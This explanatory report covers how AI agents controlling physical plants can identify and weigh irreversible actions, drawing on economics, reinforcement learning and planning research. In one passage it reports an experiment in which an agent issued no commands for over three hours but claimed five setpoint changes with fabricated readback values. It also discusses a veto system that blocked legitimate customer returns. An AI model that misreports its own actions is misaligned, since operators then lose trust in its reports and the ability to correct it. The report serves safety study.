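# Teaching AI agents to treat physically irreversible actions differently

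## What is a physically irreversible action, and how does an AI agent come to take one?

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that works on a task by issuing commands to other software and reading the results. Most agents change files, databases or web pages, but some now change physical things. Joo and Kim (2026), in *Narrow and Deep*, let language-model agents adjust the temperature and humidity targets of a working air-drying plant in South Korea, and in 12 of 14 runs the agents brought the air into the required range. After each run, the experimenters' software restored the old target, which is about all it takes to undo that kind of change. Many industrial commands have effects that no later command can reverse, such as solvent running into a sewer or a pump running dry until its seals burn out.

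An action is physically irreversible if no available sequence of actions can restore the earlier physical state in time and at acceptable cost. This definition leaves open who does the restoring, what state counts as restored, what cost is acceptable, and how much time is allowed. The same command can be reversible or irreversible depending on the answers, so anyone who wants an agent to treat irreversible actions with special care has to settle them first.

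In an invented example that this report will reuse, a chemical works stores 1,000 litres of solvent in a tank. An AI agent can fill the tank from the supply line, pump its contents to an empty holding tank next door, or open a drain valve that leads to the public sewer. Pumping takes 40 minutes, and the same pump can bring the solvent back. Draining takes 10 minutes. The agent's instruction for the day is to have the tank empty by noon so that a crew can clean it.

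### The four questions

Whether an action is irreversible depends partly on who can do the restoring. In Joo and Kim's plant, each agent could write to only one target value per run. Suppose the tank agent is similarly limited and can run the transfer pump forward but not in reverse. The transfer is then irreversible for the agent, but an operator at the control panel can undo it in 40 minutes. The glossary of the IPCC (2022), the United Nations' climate-science body, counts a disturbed state as irreversible on a given timescale if natural recovery takes much longer than the disturbance did. In a plant, restoration depends mostly on people and spare parts, so "available" is best read as available to the whole site, meaning the agent, its operators and anyone they can call in soon enough.

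Deciding what state to restore is easier to get wrong. If the agent drains the tank, a lorry can deliver another 1,000 litres of the same grade the next morning, and the level gauge will read as before, but the drained solvent will still be in the sewer. That solvent is part of the state too, though no instrument on the tank measures it. Anyone who describes the state by the gauge alone will wrongly conclude that draining is reversible.

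Whether a physical action is irreversible depends partly on money. A contractor with enough pumps and tankers might recover much of the solvent from a sewer. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026), which classifies software agents' actions by how far they can be undone, calls an action irreversible when no compensation exists or when the cost of compensating is prohibitive. Applying that definition requires someone to decide what cost counts as prohibitive.

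The IPCC glossary considers recovery over hundreds to thousands of years, but a plant operates on a timescale of hours. The relevant period there is the recovery window, the time after an action during which someone can still undo or contain its effect. Suppose the plant's sewer pipe has a gate at the site boundary, and the solvent takes six minutes to reach it. Shutting the gate at minute five keeps all the solvent on site, but by minute seven some of it is gone for good, even though the agent has issued no further command.

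### Harm, and the ways a change becomes permanent

Whether an action can be reversed is separate from how serious it is. An agent that drills a hole in scrap metal makes a permanent change that nobody will mind. If an agent halts a bottling line for a day, the owner may lose a lot of money, but pressing start returns every machine to its previous condition.

Safety engineers often link permanence with severity, and they have some reason to. *Safety engineering guidelines*, from the industrial automation equipment maker Festo, reproduces a risk chart from the machine-safety standard ISO 13849-1. The chart grades injuries as slight, which is "normally reversible", or serious, which is normally irreversible or fatal. Permanence is a fair proxy for severity when people are injured, but a poor one for changes to equipment and materials. A rule based on permanence alone would hold up all drilling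 and sawing in a factory, because every cut is permanent.

Changes also become permanent in different ways. Destruction breaks up a structure, as when a motor burns out. It is often less serious than it looks, because a spare motor restores the function for a known price. Release lets matter or energy escape to where no one can control it. The drained solvent is chemically unchanged, but it has spread through a sewer and is hard to collect. Injury to a person is a separate case because a person can't be replaced, and no sum of money makes the loss an acceptable repair cost.

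Using up material is irreversible, but it is so common that it is easy to overlook. Many laboratory measurements consume the sample they measure, so an agent running such an instrument does something irreversible with every successful command. Whether this matters depends on how much sample is left. Taking a drop from a litre is routine, but the experiment ends if the agent uses the last of the sample.

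A missed recovery window differs from the other cases because the agent may have done nothing at all. In one of Joo and Kim's temperature runs, the agent issued no command for 3 hours and 10 minutes but reported five setpoint changes, four of them with values supposedly read back from the plant. This did no damage in an air-conditioned chamber. If a drain valve had been open and the agent had had six minutes to close the gate, the same inactivity would have made it miss the recovery window. An account of irreversible actions that covers only commands therefore omits much of the danger.

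A series of individually reversible steps can also have an irreversible result. If a second tank beside the first holds a different solvent, pumping either tank into the empty holding tank is reversible, but pumping both creates a mixture that no pump can separate. Whether an action is reversible therefore depends on the state of the plant, and a fixed list of "safe commands" will miss cases like this one. *Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) cites evidence of the same problem in software, where individually safe tool calls did harm when chained because no step checked whether the one before it had succeeded. The paper adds that an early irreversible action limits the corrections available at every later step.

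Small steps can also add up. Joo and Kim's software limited the size of each change and, separately, the total change over a run. Of the 61 commands that reached the software, one exceeded the single-step limit and nine exceeded the cumulative limit. Nothing permanent was at stake, but checking each step on its own would presumably have let those nine through.

### Why there is no general undo

People who work with computers are used to undoing their actions. In an interview with the programmers' magazine Dr. Dobb's, the database researcher Jim Gray explained that a word processor can undo changes because it keeps a journal of them, including the old values, and can step backwards through it. He added that this works only if the actions are reversible. Drilling a hole in a piece of metal, for example, is irreversible.

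In database terms, a transaction is a group of changes that either all take effect or leave no trace. *The Transaction Concept* (Gray, 1981) divides the actions inside a transaction into three kinds. Unprotected actions, such as writing to a temporary file, are ones nobody needs to undo. Protected actions are ones the system can and must undo if the transaction fails. "Real" actions, such as operating a cash dispenser or an airplane wing, are ones nobody can undo. Gray illustrates the limits of a journal with the Greek myth of Theseus, who unrolled a ball of string on his way into the Labyrinth and followed it back out. The string let him retrace his steps, but it could not revive the Minotaur he had killed.

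Keeping every old version instead of a journal has the same limit. Gray considered systems in which no value is ever overwritten and each version carries a time stamp, but he could not see how to model a write to a real device, such as the rods of a nuclear reactor, as one more version. A file is only data, so restoring the data restores the file. But a record that reads "level: 1,000 litres" only describes the tank, so restoring the record leaves the tank empty. Refilling it takes solvent, energy and time, while the rest of the plant keeps running. Computer scientists who study crash recovery use the term "outside world", which *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems* defines as all the input and output devices that cannot roll back.

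Zhai and colleagues separate a language-model agent's context, the text it has accumulated so far, from the state of the world. An operator can always restore the context to an earlier point, but can only partly restore the world. Restoring only the context could make matters worse, because an agent whose context ends just before it opened a valve has no record that the valve is open.

The remaining option is compensation. In Gray's example, a firm that has underpaid an employee makes a second payment and leaves the first on the books. Physical compensation means cleaning up, replacing or treating, and it usually leaves some lasting effect. A true physical undo, such as the return pump on the solvent tank, exists because an engineer built it for that particular action.

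### From a sentence to a valve

A language model only produces text, so it can move a valve only through other systems. The software around the model checks its output for a tool call, a structured line that names a function and its arguments, such as one that sets the tank level to zero. The tool then writes that number into the plant's control system as a setpoint, the target value that an automatic controller is designed to hold.

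From there on, the machinery is conventional. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US standards institute NIST, describes the control loop. A sensor measures a physical property, and a controller compares the measurement with the setpoint and sends a signal to an actuator, a device such as a valve, motor or heater that turns the signal into a physical change. These loops repeat every few milliseconds to every few minutes, and they can be nested, so that one loop's result becomes another's setpoint. Together they form the basic process control system, the ordinary automation that keeps a plant at its setpoints.

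An agent may therefore take an irreversible action without ever naming it. If the controller on the solvent tank lowers the level by opening the drain, a request for level zero sends the solvent to the sewer. The word "drain" is not in the agent's output but in the plant's configuration, which somebody may have written years earlier.

Joo and Kim put fixed program code between the agent's tool call and the controller. The code checked whether the run allowed the agent to change that setpoint, whether the value was in the permitted range, whether a person had recently written to the plant, and whether the change was within the limits on size and frequency. It wrote the value, read it back and logged the command only after the command passed these checks. It refused 25 of the 61 commands, including 15 that named a setpoint the agent was not allowed to change. The experimenters had deliberately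 not told the agents which setpoint that was.

In their runs, the dew point of the air entered its target band 15 to 21 minutes after the first accepted command. The chamber temperature took 57 to 65 minutes in the runs that succeeded. An agent that acts and then watches for the result needs that result to appear before the recovery window closes. In the tank example, with six minutes to spare, a delay that long would make watching useless.

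The chain from model to physical action can be shorter. In *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs* (2025), language-model agents sent power commands straight to two small laboratory heaters while a fan blew on one of them to simulate a fault. Another agent checked that the requested power was within a physically plausible range of 0 to 0.3 watts. In an emulated version of the set-up, the experimenters paused the process for 30 seconds at a time so that the model could finish computing, but a real tank would keep draining during that time.

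The safety instrumented system is separate from this chain. It has its own sensors, logic and actuators, and it brings a plant to a safe state, a condition in which equipment can remain without causing harm, when a measurement crosses a set limit. NIST describes it as often independent of the basic process control system, so that a failure there does not impair it, although some modern designs let the two communicate. On the solvent tank, it might shut the supply valve before the tank overflows, regardless of who or what requested more solvent. But engineers design such a system to handle events they have identified beforehand. A tank that empties through its own drain stays within its level and pressure limits, so the safety system will not react unless someone listed "solvent to sewer" as a hazard and installed a sensor to detect it.

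Engineers commonly describe all this equipment with the Purdue model, which sorts a plant's devices and networks into layers. The table applies the model to the tank.

| Purdue level | What sits there | In the tank example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors and actuators | Level gauge, pumps, drain valve |
| 1 | Local controllers | The controller that holds the level at its setpoint |
| 2 | Supervision of one process | The operator's screen, where setpoints are entered |
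| 3 | Supervision of the whole site | The schedule that frees the tank for cleaning |
| 4 and 5 | Business networks | The order for more solvent |

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight partner agencies, places the typical use of language models at levels 4 and 5, where they may work on data exported from the plant. Simpler predictive models are typical of levels 0 to 3. The agencies advise owners to limit active AI control without a human in the loop, and write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". Joo and Kim's agents were already writing setpoints for a level 1 controller, well below the levels that CISA considers typical for language models.

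### State, policy and reward

Much of the research on cautious agents comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns by trial and error. In this field, the state is everything about the world at a given moment that affects what can happen next. A policy is the rule the agent follows to choose an action in each state. The reward is a number the agent receives after each step, and training adjusts the policy to make the total reward as large as possible.

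Suppose an action *a*, taken in state *s*, leads to state *s′*. The action is irreversible if no sequence of available actions leads from *s′* back to *s*, or to a state that counts as equivalent, within a time limit *T* and a cost limit *C*. Applying this definition still requires answering the four questions of which actions are available, which states count as equivalent, and what values *C* and *T* take.

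Suppose the tank agent gets a reward of 1 for emptying the tank by noon, minus 0.01 for every minute the job takes. Pumping the solvent to the holding tank takes 40 minutes and earns 0.60, while draining it takes 10 minutes and earns 0.90. The policy with the highest reward is to open the drain, because the reward depends only on the tank's level and the time. A language-model agent that never trained on such a reward can also open the drain, because it was told to empty the tank and draining is the quickest way to do that.

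## How much extra caution does irreversibility justify?

Including the sewer in the tank agent's reward would help, but it isn't quite enough. An agent can weigh every possible harm correctly and still drain the tank too readily if it doesn't account for what it might learn later.

In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) considered whether to preserve a redwood forest or open it to logging before anyone knows what the forest is worth. Logging can be postponed but not undone, so they concluded that an analyst should reduce its expected benefits to account for the options it closes. In *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, Henry (1974) studied a proposed ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. He proved that a planner who replaces each uncertain quantity with its average will choose the irreversible option too often, even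 if the planner does not dislike risk. Economists call this result the irreversibility effect.

The effect occurs only when the costs and benefits are uncertain, time will reduce the uncertainty, and at least one of the alternatives is irreversible. *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (Sunstein, 2008) quotes these conditions from a later paper by Fisher. An agent deciding whether to open a drain valve often faces all three.

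### The drain-or-test calculation

Suppose the holding tank is out of service, so the agent can empty the solvent tank only by draining it. The agent estimates a 95% chance that the batch inside is waste, which the works has a permit to discharge. Draining gains 10 units of value if the batch is waste and loses 100 if it is good solvent. Leaving the tank alone is worth 0.

Draining now has an expected value of 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5. That is more than 0, so an agent that compares only "drain" with "don't drain" opens the valve.

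Suppose the agent can first run a perfectly accurate laboratory test, which lowers the payoff by 1, including the effect of the delay. If the result is "waste", the agent drains the tank and gains 10. Otherwise it leaves the valve shut. Testing first is worth 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 0 − 1 = 8.5, nearly twice as much as draining at once.

If an operator could undo a mistaken drain for 2, acting at once would be worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 2 = 9.4, and the test would be a waste of money. Only the cost of undoing a mistake differs between the two cases; the agent's 5% doubt about the batch and the gain from being right are the same.

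Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives the general form. Option value is the difference between choosing after the news arrives and choosing before it:

option value = E[max(keep, drain)] − max(E[keep], E[drain])

Here E stands for the expected value. With the tank's numbers, the first term is 9.5 and the second is 4.5, so the option value is 5. That is the most the works should pay for a perfect test. The option value can never be negative, because someone who learns more can always do what they would have done anyway. It also doesn't depend on disliking risk. Fisher admits that using averages in place of uncertain future benefits may seem irrational, but adds that generations of cost-benefit analysts, himself included, have done it.

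### When a test pays

Let *p* be the chance that the batch is good solvent. Draining at once is worth 10 − 110*p*, and testing first is worth 9 − 10*p*. The difference is 100*p* − 1, so testing first is better when *p* is above 1%.

Without a test, the agent should drain the tank whenever *p* is below about 9.1%, where 10 − 110*p* equals zero. If a test is available, the agent should drain immediately only if *p* is below 1%, test between 1% and 90%, and leave the tank alone without testing above 90%. If an operator can undo the drain for 2, the threshold for draining without testing first rises from 1% to 50%.

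More generally, a perfect check is worth making when the chance of error times the loss the check would prevent exceeds the cost of the check. Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, reached the same rule for firms deciding when to build. A firm should commit only when the cost of waiting exceeds the expected value of the information it would gain. A check that misses some errors prevents less of the loss. If the laboratory misses one good batch in ten, testing is worth 8.0 instead of 8.5, and the chance of error needed to justify testing rises only from 1% to about 1.1%.

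The calculation is more vulnerable to errors in the agent's own estimate of *p*. A 1% threshold helps only if the agent can tell a 0.5% chance of error from a 3% chance. If it estimates 0.5% when the truth is 3%, it skips the test and earns 6.7 on average instead of the 8.7 it would have earned by testing. If it makes the opposite mistake and tests a batch that is certainly waste, it loses only 1. Unless there is good evidence that the agent's estimates match its actual error rate, it should test somewhat more often than those estimates imply.

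Common ways of scoring AI agents ignore how much harm a failure does. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian cite Kapoor and colleagues' observation that graders of web agents give the same zero to an agent that abstains and to one that leaks a user's credit card. Under such a score, a ruined batch counts as no worse than an unemptied tank, so the loss of 100 drops out of the calculation and a test is never worth running.

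### Many actions and many copies

A risk that looks small for one action can become large when an agent issues thousands of commands. Suppose each action carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of ruin, meaning a loss that ends the whole operation. If the risks are independent, the chance of ruin over 10,000 actions is 1 − (1 − 0.0001)^10,000, or about 63%. Keeping the total below 1% over the same run would require a risk of about one in a million per action.

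Ruin also prevents all later gains. At a risk of 1 in 10,000 per action, the plant completes about 6,300 of the 10,000 actions on average, compared with about 7,900 at 1 in 20,000. A check that halves the risk is therefore worthwhile even if it reduces the gain from every action by almost a fifth, before counting the damage from ruin itself. Someone who considered one action at a time would see the risk fall from 0.01% to 0.005% and would probably skip the check.

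The calculation changes if one model runs many plants. Suppose copies of a model run 1,000 plants, and each copy has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a ruinous error on a given day. If the errors are independent, there is about a 10% chance that at least one plant fails that day, and almost no chance that many do. If every copy would make the same mistake, such as misreading the same label, there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that all 1,000 plants fail together. The average number of failures is the same in both cases, but a society can recover from losing one plant far more easily than from losing 1,000.

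Shared errors also weaken cross-checks. If two reviewers each miss one bad command in 100 and err independently, they will both miss only one in 10,000. If the second reviewer is a copy of the first and makes the same mistakes, the pair still misses one in 100. How often real copies share errors has to be measured. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian tested seven model families in 144 scenarios and found that the tendency to proceed without justification took opposite forms in different families, which at least suggests that copies of one model lean the same way.

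### Is this more than correct arithmetic?

A decision theorist may object, correctly, that an agent needs no separate principle about irreversibility if it maximises expected utility and lists "test first" among its options. It gets 8.5 for testing and 4.5 for draining, so it tests. Fisher himself describes option value as a value of information, and the OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, warns against treating it as one more component of an asset's worth. An agent that ran the full calculation and then added a premium for irreversibility would count that value twice.

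The principle is a correction for agents that don't do the full calculation, perhaps because they never list the test as an option or can't say what it would reveal. Most agents, human or artificial, are sometimes in that position.

The size of the correction varies a lot. The OECD chapter describes a study of Costa Rican tropical forests by Bulte and colleagues, in which option value justified more conservation but mattered much less than ordinary questions such as how to value the forests' benefits to other countries. But in a survey of 158 people about water quality in Clear Lake, Iowa, respondents priced giving up a year of learning at more than 75% of what they would pay for the improvement. Too few studies exist to justify applying a standard percentage from forests and lakes to valves, so the works has to calculate its own correction.

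### Conditions under which the effect fails

Epstein (1980), in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, showed that the irreversibility effect is not universal. It always holds when the choice is all or nothing. Someone who has already committed can't use new information, so the prospect of better information raises the value of keeping the choice open without changing the value of committing. The effect also holds in Epstein's model of a planner who can pave farmland bit by bit but can never turn highway back into farmland.

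The case for extra caution can fail when the early choice changes how much the later one is worth. In Epstein's savings model, a consumer divides a fixed sum between three periods and learns something about the return on savings before the second decision. Money spent cannot be recovered, but whether the prospect of better information makes the consumer save more at the start depends on relative risk aversion, a measure of how strongly someone dislikes gambling with a given share of their wealth. The consumer saves more if it is below 1, but less if it is above 1, because better information improves the outlook for the future and reduces the need to provide for it. An agent dividing a scarce laboratory sample between today's measurement and later ones faces a similar problem, so using less now is not automatically right.

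Economists still disagree about how much this matters. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, argued that later authors had mistaken sufficient conditions for necessary ones, and that the effect truly fails only in special cases of little practical importance. Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) had found that the prospect of scientific progress justifies earlier cuts in the use of a possibly harmful good only under quite restrictive, though plausible, assumptions about attitudes to risk. Salanié and Treich (2009), in *Option Value and Flexibility*, traced much of the classical result to the way economists model irreversibility. The effect holds in the standard models when going back is impossible, but it may vanish when going back merely costs more the further one has gone. Even in a version of Arrow and Fisher's forest, it then depends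 on fine details of the cost curve.

This is fairly good news for physical actions. Opening a valve that sends solvent into a sewer is close to the all-or-nothing case, where nobody disputes the effect. Changing a temperature setpoint that an operator can restore with some loss is closer to the disputed case. Even there, the information never has negative value, but it is unclear whether the best first step is a smaller one.

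Delay is also pointless if nothing will be learned from it, as the OECD chapter notes. An agent that waits an hour before draining, with no sample at the laboratory and nobody looking at the batch record, holds up the work without learning anything. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian include a similar requirement in what they call informed abstention, in which the agent blocks its next action, names what is missing and takes a definite step to get it.

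### When waiting closes options

So far, leaving the valve shut has been the safe choice. Sunstein points out that every option in a decision may have irreversible effects. Cutting fossil fuel use limits lasting climate change, but it may increase reliance on nuclear power, which has lasting risks of its own, and nobody can recover the money spent on the cuts. In a separate essay on the precautionary principle, Sunstein argues that trying to be cautious about everything rules out every option, including doing nothing.

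Suppose testing the tank takes an hour and there is a chance *r* that the tank ruptures in that time, for a loss of 100. Testing first is then worth 8.5 − 109.5*r*, which is better than draining at once only if *r* is below about 3.7%. Above that, by the same calculation, the agent should drain the tank without knowing what is in it. For equipment with no safe state, such as an aircraft in flight, a rule of "when in doubt, do nothing" would be dangerous.

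A reversible step is often better than either taking an irreversible action or waiting. If solvent is already running towards the sewer, the agent can shut the gate at the site boundary, which someone can reopen later, and then find out what the solvent is. Caution in that case means shutting the gate quickly, within the six-minute recovery window.

### Rules for an agent

Partnership on AI's report *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* lists three factors that determine how closely an agent needs watching: the stakes of its actions, their reversibility, and its affordances, meaning what its design enables it to do. An agent that picks and chains its own tools and remembers earlier sessions has wider affordances than one confined to a fixed workflow. The report's examples of irreversible actions are digital, such as payments, deleted data and sent messages, but the same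 factors apply in an industrial plant.

The tank calculation combines stakes, reversibility and affordances. Stakes and reversibility determine the loss from a mistake, which is the smaller of the harm it does and the cost of undoing it in time. Reach, the physical side of affordances, is the number of things one mistaken belief can affect, and it multiplies that loss. In the table, every check costs 1 and is always correct.

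| Action | Loss if mistaken | Check when the chance of error exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Drill a hole in scrap metal | 0.5 | Never worth checking |
| Drain a tank, with an undo costing 2 | 2 | 50% |
| Drain a tank, with no undo | 100 | 1% |
| Drain 20 tanks filled from one batch, with no undo | 2,000 | 0.05% |

A site that uses such a table should set its limits for the whole run of actions and for all copies of a model together, since a threshold that looks strict for one command may be lax for 10,000. The cost column should include everything the check uses, including the attention of anyone the agent asks. Some losses do not belong in the table. Sunstein describes a second sense of irreversibility, in which what is lost is different in kind from money and no sum can replace it. He draws no particular rule from this, but a plant can set a fixed limit on the risk of injury to people and let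 the agent optimise only within that limit.

Reach is often the easiest of the three factors to change. If the agent may drain only one of the 20 tanks before someone checks what came out, a mistake about the batch causes a loss of 100 instead of 2,000, and the first tank serves as a test for the other 19.

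## Can an agent tell in advance that an action cannot be undone?

The penalty for draining the tank by mistake was 2 when an operator could undo it and 100 when nobody could, so an agent needs to know whether an action can be undone before it decides how much checking to do. Researchers have taken two approaches. Some have a program learn which changes never reverse from records of past behaviour. Others have people write down what would undo each command.

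### Learning from the order of events

*Self-Supervised Reversibility-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Ferret, 2021) illustrates the learned approach with a glass and a rubber ball. A glass knocked off a table is always whole on the table before it is in pieces on the floor. A ball bounces back, so a snapshot of it at table height is equally likely to come before or after a snapshot of it on the floor. If two observations always come in the same order, the change between them is probably irreversible.

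*There Is No Turning Back* (Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues, 2021) describes a method that trains a neural network to predict which of two observations came first. The method picks the observations from a record of an agent's behaviour, no more than a fixed number of steps apart, and shuffles them. The record provides the correct order, so nobody has to label any action as reversible. If the network's confidence that one observation precedes the other is above a chosen threshold, the method treats the step between them as irreversible.

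The ideal measure of whether an action can be undone is the agent's best chance, over all possible policies, of getting back to state *s* after taking action *a* there. No one can try every policy, so a substitute score uses the order of events. It is the probability that an observation of *s* comes after an observation of the state that *a* led to. This score is provably at least half the chance that the agent, under its current policy, ever returns to *s*. A score of 0.01 therefore means at most a 2% chance of return, but a high score doesn't show that return is likely.

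The proof covers only the agent's current behaviour, and an action may look irreversible because the agent never reverses it. To rule that out, Grinsztajn and colleagues assume that the agent takes every action in every state with probability at least *ρ*. An action that can be reversed in *K* steps must then score at least *ρ*^*K*/2. This guarantee weakens quickly as *K* grows. One of their examples is a move in Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player can push boxes but not pull them, that takes at least 17 moves to undo. If the agent tries each move at least 10% of the time, the score would have to fall below 5 × 10⁻¹⁸ to show that 17 moves are not enough. No classifier is that precise, so in practice the threshold is set by trial and error.

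Even so, the method worked well in games. One test was to balance a pole on a moving cart. The experimenters trained the classifier on random play, which lasted 20 steps on average. They then let an agent keep choosing at random but rejected every move that scored too low. With a suitable threshold, the agent kept the pole up for all 50,000 steps, while two standard learning agents reached at most 1,152 and 2,801. In Sokoban, an agent that paid a penalty for moves flagged as irreversible solved virtually all of 1,000 levels. Ferret estimates that only about 1% of Sokoban moves are irreversible but that about half of the levels require at least one, so the penalty evidently did not stop the agent from making the necessary ones.

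### A number that rises over time

Rahaman, Wolf and colleagues (2019), in *Learning the Arrow of Time*, had earlier tried something similar with a single number in place of pairs. They trained a neural network to give each state a value *h* that rises as much as possible over time. A penalty on changes in *h*, whose strength is *λ*, keeps it from rising without limit:

maximise E[*h*(next) − *h*(now)] − *λ* E[(*h*(next) − *h*(now))²]

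For two states A and B, *α* is the share of the observed moves between them that go from A to B. If *h* is *d* higher at B than at A, its average rise per move is (2*α* − 1)*d* and the penalty is *λd*². The average rise minus the penalty is greatest when *d* = (2*α* − 1)/(2*λ*). This value is zero when moves go both ways equally often and largest when every move goes from A to B. So *h* should stay level through reversible changes and jump at one-way ones.

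In a small grid world where the agent destroyed any vase it walked into, each broken vase raised *h* by roughly the same amount, so the network had in effect learned to count them. In Sokoban, *h* rose sharply when the agent pushed a box against a wall.

The method detects a direction only if the system has one. Rahaman and colleagues trained it on a car that rolls in a valley. Without friction, the car swung back and forth indefinitely, and *h* was almost flat. With friction, *h* was highest where the car stood still at the bottom. But a competent driver can get the car out of the valley, which is the goal in the standard version of this task. The function had measured what tends to happen under random driving, not what is impossible to reverse. A warm tank that cools overnight would presumably look irreversible in the same way, although a heater can warm it again.

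### Habits, clocks and missing accidents

Both methods can mistake a habitual order of events for an irreversible one. Grinsztajn and colleagues warn that if an agent always visits one state before another, the classifier will learn that order whether or not the agent could go back. To avoid this, they rely on agents that are still learning and behave somewhat randomly. Rahaman and colleagues give the example of kintsugi, the Japanese craft of mending broken pottery. In records of a mender at work, whole vases follow broken ones, so *h* would be higher for the whole ones. They instead collected records from an agent that acts entirely at random. They admit that such an agent explores complicated environments poorly, and it would also be unsafe in a setting such as a chemical plant.

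They also added a clock to the state, which made *h* rise steadily even when nothing irreversible was happening. The jumps for broken vases mostly remained visible. Plant data contain many similar counters, including batch numbers and the running hours of pumps.

Either method would give wrong answers about the solvent tank. If a lorry refills it every morning, the level falls and rises like the rubber ball, *α* is 0.5, and draining looks perfectly reversible. If the operators always heat a batch after filling the tank and never cool it, heating looks irreversible, though they could cool the batch at any time. A sensor in the sewer would correct the mistake about draining only if the records included times when solvent had reached the sewer.

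That requirement is easy to miss in the published results. Grinsztajn and colleagues built a toy field in which grass turns brown permanently when the agent steps on it. Their agent reached its goal without spoiling any grass at any point in training. But the classifier that kept it off the grass had learned from an earlier agent that moved at random and had presumably spoiled a lot of it. This does no harm in a simulation, but collecting the same kind of examples at the works would require actually draining the tank.

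Sorstkins, Tariq and Bilal (2025), in *Learning to Undo*, list further weaknesses. The fixed time window misses undos that take longer, and one threshold has to work for every kind of action. They replaced the classifier with a count of how often the agent returned to its earlier state within *K* steps, and added a rollback that restores the agent's previous state after a bad move. Falls in a cliff-walking game dropped by more than 99.8%. Their tests show that the rollback produced most of this gain, but that kind of rollback exists only in simulation, because a physical plant has no equivalent way to restore its earlier state.

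The order of observations also doesn't help an agent recognize damage that has already happened. Shaik and Venkataraman (2026) point out in *REVERSAL-BENCH* that an object lying on the floor beyond a robot's reach looks the same at every moment, so a classifier that predicts order cannot distinguish it from an object resting harmlessly. This limitation matters less for predicting a fall than for noticing afterwards that help is needed.

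They instead used a simulator to generate the labels, by saving a state, trying recovery routines from it, and then restoring it exactly. A predictor trained on these labels scored up to 0.996 at detecting when a robot arm was about to lose a cube off a table, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But a warning is useful only if it comes while the agent can still choose not to act, and these predictions often came too late. At one of the harder settings, the cube fell in 95% of runs with or without a safety controller, because it was already sliding towards the edge and the arm couldn't get in front of it.

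Shaik and Venkataraman also showed camera images to Qwen2-VL, a vision-language model, and asked it whether the robot could still recover. It scored 0.52, close to guessing. A simple classifier that read the model's internal features scored above 0.95, so the features contained the relevant information, but the model's answers did not reflect it. However, such classifiers did not generalize to different kinds of task, and Qwen2-VL dates from 2024, so it is poor evidence about current models.

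### Declaring the undo in advance

Planning, an older branch of AI, can identify irreversible actions without an accident happening first. A planner works from written descriptions of actions that state what must be true before each action and what changes afterwards. Planning theory also calls an action reversible if some sequence of actions leads back to the starting state. The planner can search for that sequence without anyone carrying out the action, so the tank is still full when it finds that opening the drain is irreversible.

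Some actions can be undone by the same sequence of steps from every starting state, while others need different sequences in different states. Morak, Chrpa and colleagues (2026) extended the question from single actions to templates such as "pump tank X into tank Y", and found that some of the resulting problems are undecidable, meaning that no program can solve every case. A plant with a fixed list of tanks can avoid this by checking each pair. The check still depends on complete descriptions of the actions. If the description of draining a tank mentions only the tank's level, refilling the tank will count as an undo.

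*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to language-model agents. A person, called the curator, records how each command relates to the others, using five types of relation. Before the agent's call goes through, the program looks for a sequence of commands that would undo it, given the current state. Each step's score depends on its type and on *w*, the curator's confidence in the entry, which is at most 1. The tank examples in the table are invented.

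| Relation | Score | Example at the tank |
|---|---|---|
| Another command exactly reverses the effect | *w* | Closing a vent after opening it |
| The effect is reversible while a stated condition holds | *w* if it holds, otherwise 0 | Pumping solvent into a holding tank that is empty |
| Another command makes up for the effect, at a known loss | *w* × (1 − loss) | Reheating a batch that has cooled |
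| The action uses something up | 0 | Measuring the last of a sample |
| The effect reaches the outside world | 0 | Draining solvent into the sewer |

The sequence gets the score of its weakest step, so one irreversible step brings the score to zero. POLAR vetoes the call if the score is below 0.80 or if it finds no complete undo. An entry with a confidence of 0.95 passes if the loss is 10%, with a score of 0.855, but fails if the loss is 20%, with a score of 0.76. The outcome can therefore depend on a number the curator estimated.

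Kang and colleagues tested POLAR on simulated customer-service tasks for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. They used six fairly small models and attempted 150 runs for each pair of model and business. POLAR improved the average task reward in only 8 of the 18 pairs. On the airline tasks, the four weaker models gained between 0.11 and 0.18, while the two strongest lost 0.07 and 0.12. On the shop tasks, those two lost more than 0.2. The shop calls that POLAR blocked most often were returns and exchanges of delivered goods, which customers may be entitled to request.

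The search for an undo may contribute little to the gains. The airline's entries contain no exact inverses, so when the experimenters allowed only exact inverses, POLAR refused nearly every call that would change anything. It still gained 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full system in the same set of tests. Task reward also doesn't measure how much harm the vetoes prevented, and POLAR never carried out or simulated the undo sequences it found.

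A fixed veto would also be wrong for the tank if the laboratory has confirmed that the batch is waste. The works should then drain it and collect its 10 units of value, but POLAR would refuse because draining can't be undone. The score is useful for deciding how much checking an action needs, but not whether the action is right. Kang and colleagues built a version that asks the user for consent instead of refusing, but their surviving records do not allow a comparison of its results.

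### Five classes for 536 tools

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts commands into five classes instead of scoring them. R0 commands have no effect, and R1 commands can be undone by the agent, which can restore the earlier state exactly. After an R2 command, a known further action can produce an acceptable equivalent of that state with limited effort or expense. R3 commands are hard to recover from, for instance because a person has to step in, and R4 commands are irreversible. Under the suggested policy, an agent may carry out R0 actions freely and R1 actions if it reports them afterwards. R2 and R3 actions normally require approval, and the agent may never take an R4 action on its own authority. An unclassified command counts as R4.

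An action belongs in R1 only if someone has recorded the earlier state in full, the agent can restore that state without another person's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the changed state. An audit log may meet the first condition without allowing the agent to restore anything.

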